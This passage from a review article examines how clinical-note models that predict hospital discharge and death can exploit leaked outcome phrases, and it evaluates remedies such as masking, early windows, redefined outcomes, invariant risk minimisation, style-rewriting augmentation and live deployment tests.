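Cho and colleagues compared the first combination with the third. They regard the unchanged test notes as a strength, because any difference must come from what the model learned. The design resembles real use, since doctors will keep writing "home tomorrow", but it creates a mismatch between training and testing. If most blanks in the training notes replaced "tomorrow" or "discharge", and those words were more common in the notes of patients about to leave, the model could have learned that a blank means discharge. The test notes have no blanks, so that cue would disappear and recall would fall. The model's predictions would then look more cautious, even though it had learned nothing more about recovery. Cho and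 colleagues concede that blanks could become a predictive signal, but the effect on their test results described here is an inference from the design.

They also concede that they did not retrain a model with the same number of randomly chosen words hidden. Hiding random words can itself reduce overfitting, so without this random-masking control nobody can tell whether the discharge words mattered.

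The lower Brier score is the main evidence for the claim of better calibration, but standard recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities after training, can also lower the score. In the February paper, the team recalibrated models that combined notes with structured data. The Brier score fell from 0.10 to 0.08 for XGBoost and from 0.19 to 0.14 for logistic regression, while the AUROC rose by 0.01 in each case. These gains are probably overstated, because the team seems to have fitted and scored the recalibration on the same patients. Still, they show that a model's probabilities can improve with no change in the text it relies on.

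Both papers report that after retraining, SHAP values shifted from discharge words towards descriptions of pain, function and progress. This shift would be more direct evidence that the models' behaviour changed, but neither paper gives figures for it.

The comparison with structured data may not be fair either. If 22% of the test patients went home the next day, LightGBM's precision and recall imply that it misclassified about 15% of patients. At a threshold of 50%, each wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the wrong predictions alone would contribute at least 0.037 to its Brier score of 0.042. Every wrong prediction would have had to be close to 50%, and nearly every right one close to certainty. A test set with fewer next-day discharges would explain the score more easily, though this is also an inference from the published numbers.

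### Combining masked notes with structured data

In the February paper, the team also tested models that combined notes with structured data. They represented the notes by the weighted frequencies of 10,000 words and two-word phrases, and added 627 structured variables. The table gives results at a threshold of 50%, before and after SHAP-guided masking.

| Classifier | AUROC before | AUROC after | Recall before | Recall after | Brier before | Brier after |
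|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| XGBoost | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| LightGBM | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

After masking, the three tree-based models predicted no discharges, although their AUROCs stayed near 0.9. This can happen because a model can rank patients well and still give all of them a probability below 50%. Cho and colleagues conclude that masking made the models extremely conservative. They suggest changing the threshold, masking fewer words, or penalising missed discharges more heavily in training.

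The drop in recall to zero could instead come from a change in the cases, with little or no contribution from masking. After masking, the tree-based models predicted that every patient would stay, and 96% of those predictions were correct, so only about 4% of the cases were next-day discharges. In the results from before masking, 70 of the 313 validation patients (22%) went home the next day. Masking words cannot change who went home, so the two sets of results must describe different cases. When only 4% of patients go home the next day, even a good model may give few of them a probability above 50%.

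The same change undermines the comparison of Brier scores. Giving every patient the average probability scores

$$0.22 \times 0.78 \approx 0.17 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.04 \times 0.96 \approx 0.04$$

for the two groups. LightGBM's scores of 0.09 and 0.02 are each about half of these values. Rounding makes the second ratio imprecise, but there is no sign of the large improvement that the raw scores suggest.

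The logistic regression results are even harder to explain. AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.93 after masking removed information. Precision after masking was 0.69, which requires at least 13 alerts, 9 of them correct. With 9 correct alerts, a recall of 0.09 implies about 100 discharges, or roughly 2,500 cases if discharges made up 4% of them. But the validation set had only 313 patients, and the whole study had 1,956. The team may have scored individual notes instead of patients, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

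Even without this problem, the comparison would not have shown the full effect of masking, because the team had already used rules to mask the "before" notes. These rules covered words such as "discharge", "dispo" (disposition) and "dc", phrases such as "next day" and "by morning", and "tomorrow" when it appeared near wording such as "go home". The SHAP-guided procedure then masked terms from a similar list, so it may have had little left to remove.

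The paper also has smaller discrepancies. It gives the cohort size as 1,251 patients, but that is only the training set, and the three sets total 1,956. It reports that LightGBM found 51 of the 70 discharges with 17 false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.73, but its table lists 0.67 and 0.82. Cho and colleagues do not discuss these inconsistencies. The paper's results for notes alone match the November results after rounding, so the two papers are not independent tests of masking.

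A separate neural network in the February paper also flagged none of the 88 discharges in the test set. Discharges made up the usual 22% of cases, so rarity cannot be the reason. The network predicted that every patient would stay, which was correct for 78% of them. The paper does not state whether its notes were masked, so the failure could be due to masking or poor training.

### Notes selected by discharge date

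Both papers selected notes in a way that depends on the outcome. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the team kept only notes from the day of surgery. For all other patients, the team excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards. A patient who went home on the fifth day after surgery could therefore have notes from the day of surgery and the next three days.

Only patients who stayed at least three days could have these later notes. An entry headed "POD 2", meaning the second day after the operation, would show that the patient had not gone home on the first. A longer record would also suggest a longer stay. These clues are absent on the evening after surgery, when every patient has notes from only one day. A model that relied on them to recognise long stays would probably predict too many discharges at that point.

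Masking discharge words does not address this and could make a model rely on it more. The selection rule suggests this problem, but Cho and colleagues do not list it among their limitations. The November paper describes its input as notes from the day of surgery, and if that was true for every patient, the problem would not arise there. The encoder's 512-token limit might also have cut off many later notes, whereas the word frequencies in the February paper had no such limit.

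### When the masked words are useful

Masking can also remove evidence that a model should use. In hospital notes, "dc" can mean "discontinue" as well as "discharge", so masking it could hide a surgeon's order to remove a drain. "Discharge" can also mean fluid from a wound, which matters after spine surgery. The February paper's rule masks "overnight" everywhere, including in phrases such as "confused overnight", which describes a possible reason for keeping the patient in hospital.

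Even a plain statement of the discharge plan may be legitimate evidence. If a surgeon writes "likely home tomorrow" on the afternoon of the operation, the note is available that evening and useful for planning beds. Cho and colleagues present bed management as a main reason for predicting discharge, yet they describe such cues as temporally invalid. They acknowledge that some of the masked language may reflect legitimate planning and that their procedure cannot separate it from leakage. Masking is easier to justify if the model is meant to find patients who are ready to leave but whose doctors have not yet considered discharge.

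### Masking in other prediction tasks

No published experiment seems to have masked comfort-care phrases in clinical notes and then retrained a model to predict death in hospital. Marafino and colleagues worried about the terms "expired" and "CMO" (comfort measures only). They repeated their analysis on patients who had survived the first day, but did not mask the terms.

The closest result comes from coded data. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease* describes models rebuilt without the variables for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status. Performance fell to an AUROC of 0.806 for logistic regression and 0.811 for XGBoost. Respiratory failure, sepsis, age and kidney injury remained the main predictors. Removing two variables from a table is much easier than removing every mention of a decision from notes, where staff may word it in many ways.

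Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, also removed text before training a mortality model, but they targeted documentation artefacts. Their models used MIMIC-IV discharge notes to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital, and the data excluded patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice. They compared ordinary training with training on notes stripped of artefacts, including formatting marks and the placeholders left by de-identification. They ran this comparison with two encoders, retraining either the top layer or the top four layers.

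| Encoder | Layers retrained | AUROC, original | AUROC, artefacts removed | Brier, original | Brier, artefacts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | Top layer | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.091 | 0.125 |
| ClinicalBERT | Top four | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.082 | 0.091 |
| Clinical-Longformer | Top layer | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.191 | 0.136 |
| Clinical-Longformer | Top four | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.151 | 0.130 |

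The AUROC rose in one comparison and fell in three. The Brier score got better for Clinical-Longformer and worse for ClinicalBERT, including in the one comparison where the AUROC rose. About 3.6% of the test patients died, so predicting that risk for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.035, better than any model in the table. Training gave deaths far more weight than survivals, which probably made all the predicted risks too high. Changes in the Brier score may therefore mostly reflect how inflated the risks were, and the same could be true of other models trained with such weights.

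Mu and Chen also ran a control that the spine surgery papers lack. They blocked features inside ClinicalBERT instead of deleting words, and compared blocking features that a language model had labelled as artefacts with blocking the same number labelled as related to mortality. Blocking artefacts improved the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve, while blocking mortality-related features worsened both. The effect therefore depended on which features they blocked, at least in ClinicalBERT, the only encoder they tested this way.

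However, the language model's labels would do little to remove outcome phrases, because the method removes a feature only if the language model labels it unrelated to mortality. The method kept a feature for palliative care, which was among those that raised the predicted risk most. Keeping it is defensible in a model that predicts death after discharge, but the same rule would also keep "comfort measures only" in a model that predicts death in hospital.

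A masked label can survive in another part of the record. In *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used the records of 1,121 children at an Indian hospital to train a model to distinguish wheeze, bronchitis, bronchopneumonia and upper respiratory infection. They replaced these terms and their variants with a placeholder, which they excluded from the model's vocabulary so that it could not become a cue. SHAP then showed that the model relied heavily on the chest examination field, which contained phrases such as "wheeze present" and "bronchial breath sounds". The team dropped the whole field but didn't explain why "wheeze present" remained after "wheeze" had been masked.

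Dropping the field also removed what the doctor heard through the stethoscope, which is legitimate evidence for a diagnosis. The team did not report results for unmasked notes, so the effect of masking on accuracy is unknown. The remaining text added little, since a random forest was 85.8% accurate with it and 82.2% accurate without it. The measurements may also leak the diagnosis, which masking the text cannot prevent. The formula printed in the paper replaces a child's missing measurements with the average for children with the same diagnosis. If the team applied the formula as printed, the filled-in values would depend on the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

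Adam and colleagues similarly chose which race terms to delete from nursing notes by training a classifier to predict race and reading through its most predictive words. Models could still infer race from the edited notes. Race affects many parts of a note, and a decision to send a patient home or give only comfort care may also do so, through changes in drugs, visitors and the tasks nurses record. The masking test by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, is weak evidence about hospital notes because it used synthetic dialogues.

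*Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a protocol that does not yet have results, plans a better design for a model that looks for undiagnosed cases of this connective tissue disorder. The researchers will first mask the names of the disease and closely related terms in the validation notes only, to test whether the trained model depends on them. If precision falls substantially, for example by more than 10 percentage points at the same recall, they will retrain the model on masked text and use that version. Masking makes sense here because the charts of undiagnosed patients will not contain the diagnosis.

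Researchers could run a similar test on a model that predicts deaths or discharges. The November results show that a notes model retrained after masking flags fewer discharges and may rank patients slightly worse. They do not show that it has learned more about recovery, because the test included both notes that stated the plan and notes that did not. It would be more informative to compare the original and retrained models only on notes with no stated plan. If masking made the model learn more from the patient's condition, the retrained model should have a higher AUROC than the original in that group, even if its overall AUROC is lower.

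## Tests of restricted notes, redefined outcomes and changed training

Besides masking phrases, researchers can restrict which notes the model receives, redefine the outcome or the group of patients, or change how the model learns and answers. These remedies work fairly well against late notes and writing habits, but less well against decisions that staff recorded promptly.

### Early windows and gaps

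A fixed early window excludes every note written after, say, the first 24 hours, so nobody has to judge individual phrases. The models of Hsu and colleagues scored much lower on first-day notes than on the whole stay, but nobody could have obtained the whole-stay score on a ward. The real drawback is that a prediction based on first-day notes can't account for an infection on the sixth day. Rerunning the model daily would fix this, but would also add later comfort-care notes back to its input.

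A gap leaves out the time just before the outcome. Hashir and Sawhney excluded early deaths, which left a gap of at least 24 hours after their 48-hour window. Since more than half of the do-not-resuscitate decisions in the Boston study came within 12 hours of death, a gap of this length would exclude most patients whose decision came just before the window closed. But a patient who lived two more days would stay in the data, along with the note recording the decision.

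At hour 48, nobody knows who will die before hour 72, and staff would want predictions for those patients too. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* advises researchers never to select patients using data from after the prediction time, such as by excluding those who died. In this case the exclusion probably makes the test harder, because patients close to death are usually easy to rank. It could do more harm in training, because a model trained without patients who died within a day may underestimate the risk of those who need attention soonest. It would be safer to train and test on everyone present at hour 48, and to report results separately for deaths in the next 24 hours.

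The closest measurement of a gap's effect comes from Pardo and colleagues, who tested coded data and found that a 24-hour gap lowered the AUROC by about 0.08 in MIMIC-IV.

### Admission notes cut from discharge summaries

Limiting the text to what doctors knew on arrival is stricter than a 24-hour window. For *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021), van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues made substitutes for admission notes from MIMIC-III discharge summaries, because few real ones are publicly available. They kept sections that describe the patient on arrival, such as the main complaint, history of the present illness, earlier conditions, medicines and physical examination, and deleted the account of the hospital stay. Doctors checked the choice of sections. The resulting dataset had 48,745 notes of about 400 words each. The patient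 died in hospital in 5,136 of these admissions (10.5%).

The team also built a model, CORe, which learned from the later parts of old summaries before it learned the prediction task. They paired short excerpts from the admission sections with excerpts from the later sections, and trained the model to tell whether both came from the same patient. Half of the pairs combined excerpts from different patients. The model could thus learn which outcomes tend to follow which symptoms. It received only the admission sections when it made predictions.

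| Model | Text used before the prediction task | AUROC for death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | – | 0.755 |
| Distinctive words | – | 0.792 |
| Word embeddings | MIMIC-III notes | 0.799 |
| BERT | General text | 0.811 |
| ClinicalBERT | MIMIC-III notes | 0.822 |
| BioBERT | Research articles | 0.826 |
| CORe | Research articles, then paired excerpts from patient notes and medical articles | 0.840 |
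| DischargeBERT | Research articles, then all MIMIC-III discharge summaries | 0.845 |

DischargeBERT's score is problematic because its developers had pretrained it on every discharge summary in MIMIC-III, including the test patients' summaries, which described how their stays ended. Van Aken and colleagues therefore printed its results in italics. For their own pretraining, they took MIMIC summaries only from the training set.

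CORe's AUROC of 0.840 is similar to the scores of published models that used notes from the first day or two, and well below the 0.93 to 0.96 of models that used the whole stay. By this rough comparison, models predict almost as well from what is known on arrival as from notes from the first day or two. However, this comparison holds only if the reconstructed notes contain nothing that doctors learned after arrival.

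### Hindsight in the admission sections

Even the admission sections of a discharge summary are written at the end of the stay. Some stated that the patient had died, so van Aken and colleagues filtered out phrases such as "patient deceased".

Röhr, Figueroa and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Clinical Outcome Prediction for MIMIC-IV*, tried to repeat the task on newer data. They prepared 59,056 notes from intensive-care stays and 269,573 from emergency admissions, applied the same kind of filter, and trained PubMedBERT, an encoder pretrained on medical research, to predict death in hospital. It scored so highly that they examined the notes again and found that words such as "cessation" and "passed" still revealed which patients had died. They dropped the task because they could not guarantee to remove every such phrase. The MIMIC-IV benchmark therefore has no mortality score to compare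 with 0.840.

Those two words suggest that information about deaths entered the text through the physical examination section of the discharge summary. That section can contain the last examination as well as the first, and a doctor who pronounces a patient dead may record that breathing has stopped. A program that selects sections by their headings would keep both examinations.

The same problem may be smaller in MIMIC-III, since an AUROC of 0.840 is not extremely high. But it leaves room for a fair amount of leakage. Suppose that a share $s$ of the patients who died have notes that still reveal the death, that no survivor's note does, and that the model otherwise has an AUROC of 0.80. By the formula given earlier, the overall AUROC is

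$$s + (1-s) \times 0.80 ,$$

which equals 0.84 when $s = 0.2$. The score alone can't rule out that one in five of these notes gives the outcome away.

No filter would remove all hindsight from a summary. If a patient arrives with back pain and dies of a torn aorta, the doctor who writes the summary knows that the pain mattered, and may describe it more fully than anyone did on the first day. A diagnosis made on the third day can also appear in the history of the present illness. Van Aken and colleagues found that CORe predicted diagnoses already named in the admission text with an AUROC of 0.871, against 0.824 for diagnoses not named there. They say that most of the named diagnoses were long-standing diseases or conditions that staff had identified before intensive care, but the test cannot distinguish these from diagnoses that the doctor writing the summary added later.

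A more direct test would compare a model's scores on the reconstructed and original notes for the same patients, using the minority of MIMIC-III admissions that also have a physician's note from the day of arrival. Hindsight would be a likely explanation for clearly higher scores on the reconstructed notes, although those notes may also be more complete.

### Counting the move to comfort care as the event

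Researchers can keep all the notes and change what the model has to predict. If the outcome is death or a move to comfort care, whichever comes first, the 78-year-old man's outcome occurs at the 2 p.m. family meeting instead of at 10 p.m. The evaluation then excludes the model's 3 p.m. prediction and counts only those from that morning and the days before.

This definition also counts some survivors as having the outcome. In the data of Nyambod and colleagues, about a quarter of the patients with a first-day comfort-measures entry left hospital alive. Judging by the Boston study, the outcome would also come earlier for most patients who died, typically by half a day or less if comfort-care orders came roughly as late as do-not-resuscitate decisions.

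A model trained this way estimates whether the patient will die or whether the family and staff will stop trying to prolong life. The decision to stop depends partly on the patient's wishes and the doctors' habits, so the model could score well by learning which teams turn to comfort care early. Martin-Loeches and Cai raise a similar objection to models that predict treatment. Notes written before the new outcome can also leak it. A model could use "family meeting tomorrow to discuss goals" to predict that outcome, much as it could use "comfort measures only" to predict death.

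Another option is to treat the decision to move to comfort care as a competing event, which ends the period in which the outcome of interest can occur. The practical guide lists competing events among the extra outcomes that some prediction tasks require. The model would then estimate the risk of dying while treatment to prolong life continues. This suits an alert meant to bring a doctor to the bedside, but it leaves fewer deaths to learn from. If 100 of 1,000 patients die and 70 of them moved to comfort care first, only 30 deaths remain.

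No published study of clinical notes seems to have trained the same model on death alone and on either of these outcomes, so their effect on accuracy is unknown. A lower AUROC would not necessarily mean a worse model, because either outcome removes the easiest predictions from the test.

### Excluding patients by how they left hospital

The 2024 benchmark on which GPT-4 had a low F1 score tests predictions of death within 30 days of discharge. It excludes intensive-care patients who died in hospital or whose coded discharge destination was a hospice. Staff know the destination at discharge, so a hospital could apply the same rule. The model then has to predict which of the patients who went home or to another facility will die within 30 days.

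The exclusion relies on a code, and notes can reveal a plan that the code does not. Three quite different models all correctly predicted the same 29 deaths in the test set, and all 29 patients had notes that mentioned comfort care or an order against resuscitation or intubation. Some had gone home with hospice care. Correct predictions for these patients add little if the aim is to prompt a conversation about the end of life, because that conversation had probably already happened. The wording also caused errors. All three models wrongly predicted death for the same 18 patients, 13 of whom had notes that mentioned comfort care.

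Excluding patients by how their stay ended is harder to justify when the model predicts at admission. Van Aken and colleagues also had models predict length of stay in four categories, from under 3 days to over 14 days. The published category counts add up to 43,609, the number of admissions that the patient survived. The task therefore seems to exclude everyone who died in hospital, so the model estimates how long patients will stay if they survive. A hospital that used it to plan beds would have to apply it to every new patient, including those who would later die.

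In the MIMIC-IV version, the four categories add up to all 59,056 intensive-care notes, so Röhr and colleagues seem to have kept the patients who died. They also counted days in intensive care instead of days in hospital. CORe had an AUROC of 0.725 on the older task and 0.714 on the newer one, but the tasks used different patients and outcomes, so comparing the scores gives little evidence of whether prediction became harder.

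The practical guide describes a similar mistake in selecting patients by condition. Researchers who want a model for heart patients may select them by discharge codes, which don't exist when the model makes its first prediction. The guide suggests using the reason for admission or codes from earlier stays. Alternatively, predictions can start when a patient moves to the cardiology ward.

### Rewriting notes in other clinicians' styles

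Hospitals often send patients with a particular condition to particular clinicians, so a model can learn to infer the condition from a clinician's writing style. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) try to break this link by generating the notes that other clinicians would have written about the same patient.

In one version of the method, a language model does the rewriting. For each note and each other clinician, the procedure has three steps:

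1. Find notes by that clinician about similar patients, matched on the diagnosis and on other data such as vital signs.
2. Give these notes to the language model as examples, and instruct it to rewrite the original in their style.
3. Add the rewritten note to the training data with the original patient's diagnosis.

With $N$ notes and $K$ clinicians, the classifier $h$ trains on $NK$ notes and minimises its average error over all of them,

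$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\bigl(h(\hat{x}_i(c)),\,y_i\bigr),$$

where $\hat{x}_i(c)$ is note $i$ as clinician $c$ might have written it, $y_i$ is the diagnosis and $\ell$ is the error on one note. Every style now appears equally often with every diagnosis, so style no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. This takes a lot of generated text. With 10,000 notes and 20 clinicians, the language model has to write 190,000 new ones.

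The matching matters because clinicians' notes reflect their patients as well as their style. In an example from the paper, one clinician mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. A language model that imitated those notes without matching might invent high readings for a patient who never had them.

Another version of the method works with the numbers that represent each note instead of rewriting the note. It starts with the numbers for an earlier note about the patient and adds the change observed between earlier and later notes for similar patients under the chosen clinician.

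Feder and colleagues tested the approach on real clinical narratives, aiming to predict diagnoses regardless of who wrote the note. On data that differed from the training data, it was more accurate than existing methods for learning stable patterns. It is the only training method described here with direct evidence from clinical text, though the test did not involve predicting deaths or discharges. The method assumes that the recorded data include everything that affects both the choice of clinician and what a clinician would write. If a hospital sends its most anxious families to one senior doctor and doesn't record this, the rewritten notes will misrepresent that doctor's style.

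The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that people or programs asked to rewrite text to remove one shortcut may introduce another. In a mortality model, the examples for a patient who died would all come from other patients who died, because the method matches on the label. If several of those examples mention comfort care, the language model could copy the phrase into a note that never contained it.

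### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses differences between sources of data instead of new text. The researcher divides the training data into groups, such as hospitals, and trains one model on all of them. The training penalises the model if different hospitals would benefit from different adjustments to its predictions. A practical form of the method minimises

$$\sum_{e}\left[R^e+\lambda\,(g^e)^2\right],$$

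where $R^e$ is the average error in hospital $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The quantity $g^e$ is the rate at which that hospital's error would change if someone scaled all the model's scores up slightly. For a yes-or-no outcome and the standard logarithmic error, it is the average over the hospital's patients of

$$(p_i-y_i)\,\operatorname{logit} p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ the outcome.

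Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of deaths and survivals, and the only cue is whether a note mentions a chaplain. Of the patients with such a note, 80% die at one hospital and 60% at another. If these two groups are the same size, ordinary training gives all of these patients a predicted risk of 70%. Since the logit of 0.7 is about 0.85, they contribute $(0.7-0.8)\times 0.85 = -0.085$ on average at the first hospital and $+0.085$ at the second. Both add to the penalty once squared. If the model ignores the cue and predicts 50% for everyone, the logit is zero and the penalty disappears. With a large enough $\lambda$, this solution has the lower total loss, even though the cue helped prediction at both hospitals.

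Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on book reviews, news and film plots, but not on clinical text. They kept a language encoder fixed and trained only the final layer, with and without the IRM penalty. In one series of tests, they inserted words that matched the correct label in 70% of cases in one training group and 90% in the other. In the final test, the words always pointed to a wrong label. In another series, a hidden common cause influenced both the label and the inserted words. The table shows accuracy in per cent on text like the training data and on text where the link between the inserted words and the label was reversed.

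| Task | Source of the cue | Ordinary training, usual text | IRM, usual text | Ordinary training, cue reversed | IRM, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a book review helpful? | Label | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Topic of a news article | Label | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Thriller or romance? | Label | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Topic of a news article | Common cause | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
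| Thriller or romance? | Common cause | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |

Across all nine combinations tested, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points on the usual text and gained 6.9 to 58.1 when the cue reversed. A hospital would rarely face such an extreme change. If a new template only weakened a cue, the gain would be smaller and might not outweigh the loss.

The trade-off was less favourable with words that carry meaning themselves. In one test, film reviews contained the names of actors who usually appeared with praise or with criticism. A mild penalty made the model a little less sensitive to the names and left accuracy about the same, at 74.5% compared with 73.9% without it. A penalty ten times as strong removed most of the sensitivity but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

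The benefit of IRM also depends on how researchers divide the data. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier studies in which IRM helped little when the groups were the text's sources, and more when researchers had built the groups to differ in a known cue. Researchers who use MIMIC would have to divide one hospital's notes by ward, year or clinician and hope that the shortcut varies between the groups.

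### Why these methods can keep an outcome phrase

IRM discards a cue whose relationship with the outcome varies between groups. Suppose 87% of patients whose notes contain "comfort measures only" die at both hospitals. The model predicts 87%, which is right in both places, so these patients add nothing to the penalty however large $\lambda$ is. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that IRM becomes the same as ordinary training when the groups do not differ. IRM offers no protection against a phrase that precedes death equally often everywhere, and it may increase the model's reliance on the phrase by removing less stable cues that compete with it.

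Real hospitals won't have identical rates of in-hospital death after a comfort-care decision. A hospital that moves dying patients to a nearby hospice will record fewer of these deaths, and IRM might then give the comfort-care phrase less weight. In the tests by Grunenwald and colleagues, a small difference between groups was often enough to cause this. But the model would drop the phrase because of local discharge arrangements, not because the prediction came too late to be useful. It could still rely on wording about a morphine drip or a family at the bedside if the link between that wording and death was more stable across hospitals.

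Splitting the notes into those written before and after the decision would not help either. The phrase does not appear in the earlier notes, so they contain no evidence that its link with death varies.

The rewriting method has the same limit for a different reason. It removes what depends on the writer, but any competent doctor would have recorded the decision of the 78-year-old man's family, so every rewritten version of the note should still contain it in some form. Both methods are designed for shortcuts like the hospital cue that Ding and colleagues studied, where the writing reveals the source and the source predicts the label. Researchers have to deal with an outcome phrase by changing which notes, patients or outcome they use, because the phrase's timing makes it useless.

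### Correcting a language model's answers

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) leave the trained model unchanged and adjust some of its answers. The method doesn't need a list of suspected cues or extra training data, but it does require tuning two settings.

A language model processes a text in a series of layers. Researchers can convert its internal state after any layer into provisional scores for "Yes" and "No", and the difference between the two scores is the margin. A positive margin favours "Yes". The method compares the margin at an early layer, around where the model first leans clearly towards an answer, with the margin at the last layer:

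- If both layers favour the same answer and the margin has grown by more than a set threshold, the method pushes the output towards that answer. This can correct an error because the answer the model finally writes sometimes differs from the one its layers favour.
- If both favour "Yes" but the margin has not grown enough, it pushes the output towards "No".
- In all other cases, it leaves the answer alone.

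The size of the push is $2\alpha$ times the early margin, where $\alpha$ is the chosen strength. Suppose the margin is 2.0 at the early layer and 1.8 at the last, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The margin hasn't grown, so the method subtracts 2.0. If the margin is still 1.8 when the model answers, the subtraction lowers it to −0.2 and changes the answer from "Yes" to "No".

In the main test, the team used hospital discharge summaries to ask whether each patient had any of 16 diseases. It asked each question twice, describing the patient once as male and once as female, without changing the summary. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers to the two versions in 25.1% of cases overall and in 53.5% of cases for high blood pressure. With the corrections, these figures fell to 21.5% and 38.0%, but the inconsistency increased for two diseases.

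The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Correct answers were far more common than errors, so roughly 400 answers were corrected and 200 made wrong, out of about 17,000. Accuracy rose by a little over one percentage point. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong. Step-by-step reasoning had worked best in the earlier study of drinking and drug use, but mostly with much larger models.

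Sakib and colleagues also applied the method to the data from that earlier study. Deleting mentions of alcohol and smoking had changed the model's answer about drug use in 31.7% of cases, and the corrections reduced this to 16.8%.

All of the clinical tests used questions about facts in the notes, such as whether a patient had diabetes, and none required the model to predict an outcome. The method responds to how firmly a model settles on an answer, which does not show whether the evidence was recorded early enough to be useful. If a model were asked whether a patient will die and had just processed "comfort measures only", it would probably favour "Yes" more strongly from layer to layer, and the method would then push it further in that direction.

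## Evidence from simulated and real use in hospitals

Researchers have run very few note-reading prediction models on patients whose outcomes were still unknown. The best-documented one, a readmission model at NYU Langone Health in New York, ranked patients almost as well in live use as on stored records, so it probably did not depend on text written after the time of prediction. However, it gave its highest risk scores to patients whose readmission was already planned.

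### Three ways to test on later patients

| Design | What the model receives | What happens to its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Later-period test | Stored records of patients treated after the training period | Researchers compare them with known outcomes |
| Silent running | Each record as it stands at the prediction time | The system saves them without showing them to staff |
| Use in care | Each record as it stands at the prediction time | Staff see them and may act on them |

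Testing a model on records from a later period than its training data shows whether it still works with new patients and new habits of record-keeping. It doesn't show whether the model relies on text written after the time of prediction, because researchers still extract the records once they are finished. The sepsis model at Duke passed such a test, and its false alarms appeared only when it ran on live data without showing clinicians its predictions.

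Live testing prevents a model from using notes written after its prediction, but not from using a decision that staff recorded promptly. The 97% prediction for the 78-year-old man, made an hour after his family meeting, would therefore also count as a success in a live test.

A live test can therefore miss much of the inflation. In the earlier invented example, "comfort measures only" appeared in the notes of 60 of the 100 patients who died and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.90. Suppose that for 20 of those 60, staff added the phrase only after the prediction time. A live model would then find it for 40 patients, and if nothing else changed, its AUROC would be

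$$0.40 \times 0.99 + (0.40 \times 0.01 + 0.60 \times 0.99) \times 0.75 \approx 0.84 .$$

The live test removes the effect of the late text, but the AUROC is still well above 0.75. If staff had recorded all 60 decisions on time, the live AUROC would be 0.90, the same as in the retrospective test.

### A simulated deployment

A 2019 simulation used coded data from one urban hospital to predict death within a year of admission, counting discharge to a hospice as a death. The researchers developed their models on admissions from 2013 to 2016 and used data from 2017 to simulate real use. They compared two ways of choosing prediction times. One counted back from each patient's death or last visit and kept one admission per patient, or 23,579 in total. The other started from each admission as it occurred and kept 92,148.

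The two designs had similar AUROCs in cross-validation, 0.899 and 0.904. On the 2017 admissions, the model that counted back had an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.883 for the other model. Their areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.416 and 0.565. Sherman and colleagues had found a similar difference in MIMIC-III, though in this study the better model also had almost four times as many admissions to learn from. Alert thresholds chosen to give a certain precision in the count-back test set often had very different precision and recall on the 2017 admissions.

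The simulation was still easier than real use. The researchers dropped 39% of the 2017 admissions because they could not establish whether the patient had survived the year, and a hospital cannot know at admission which patients these will be. They also suspected that some fields from the day of admission contained leaked information. Testing on the 2017 data could not confirm or rule this out, because that year's stored records would also have included any late entries.

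### NYUTron

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, went further and ran a model on live notes. NYUTron is a BERT-type encoder that they pretrained on 7.25 million notes from NYU Langone's four hospitals and then fine-tuned separately for each of five tasks. It predicted readmission within 30 days from the discharge note, and death in hospital from the history and physical, the note that doctors write on admission.

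The NYUTron readmission model had an AUROC of 0.841 on randomly held-out notes from the training period and 0.802 on notes from the next seven months. From January to April 2022, it processed each discharge note when the physician signed it, without any intervention based on the results, and the AUROC was 0.787. Patients returned within 30 days after 3,271 of the 29,286 discharges. The model flagged 82% of these readmissions with a precision of 21%, so it flagged about 13,100 discharges, or 45% of the total.

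Most of the loss in performance came before the live test. Pretraining may explain some of it, since the pretraining text included most of the notes in the random test set but none from the later period. The further drop of 0.015 in live use is small, and Jiang and colleagues found that performance varied from month to month. But the live test could reveal little leakage from text added late, because doctors normally write the discharge note before any readmission, so even the stored version could rarely mention one.

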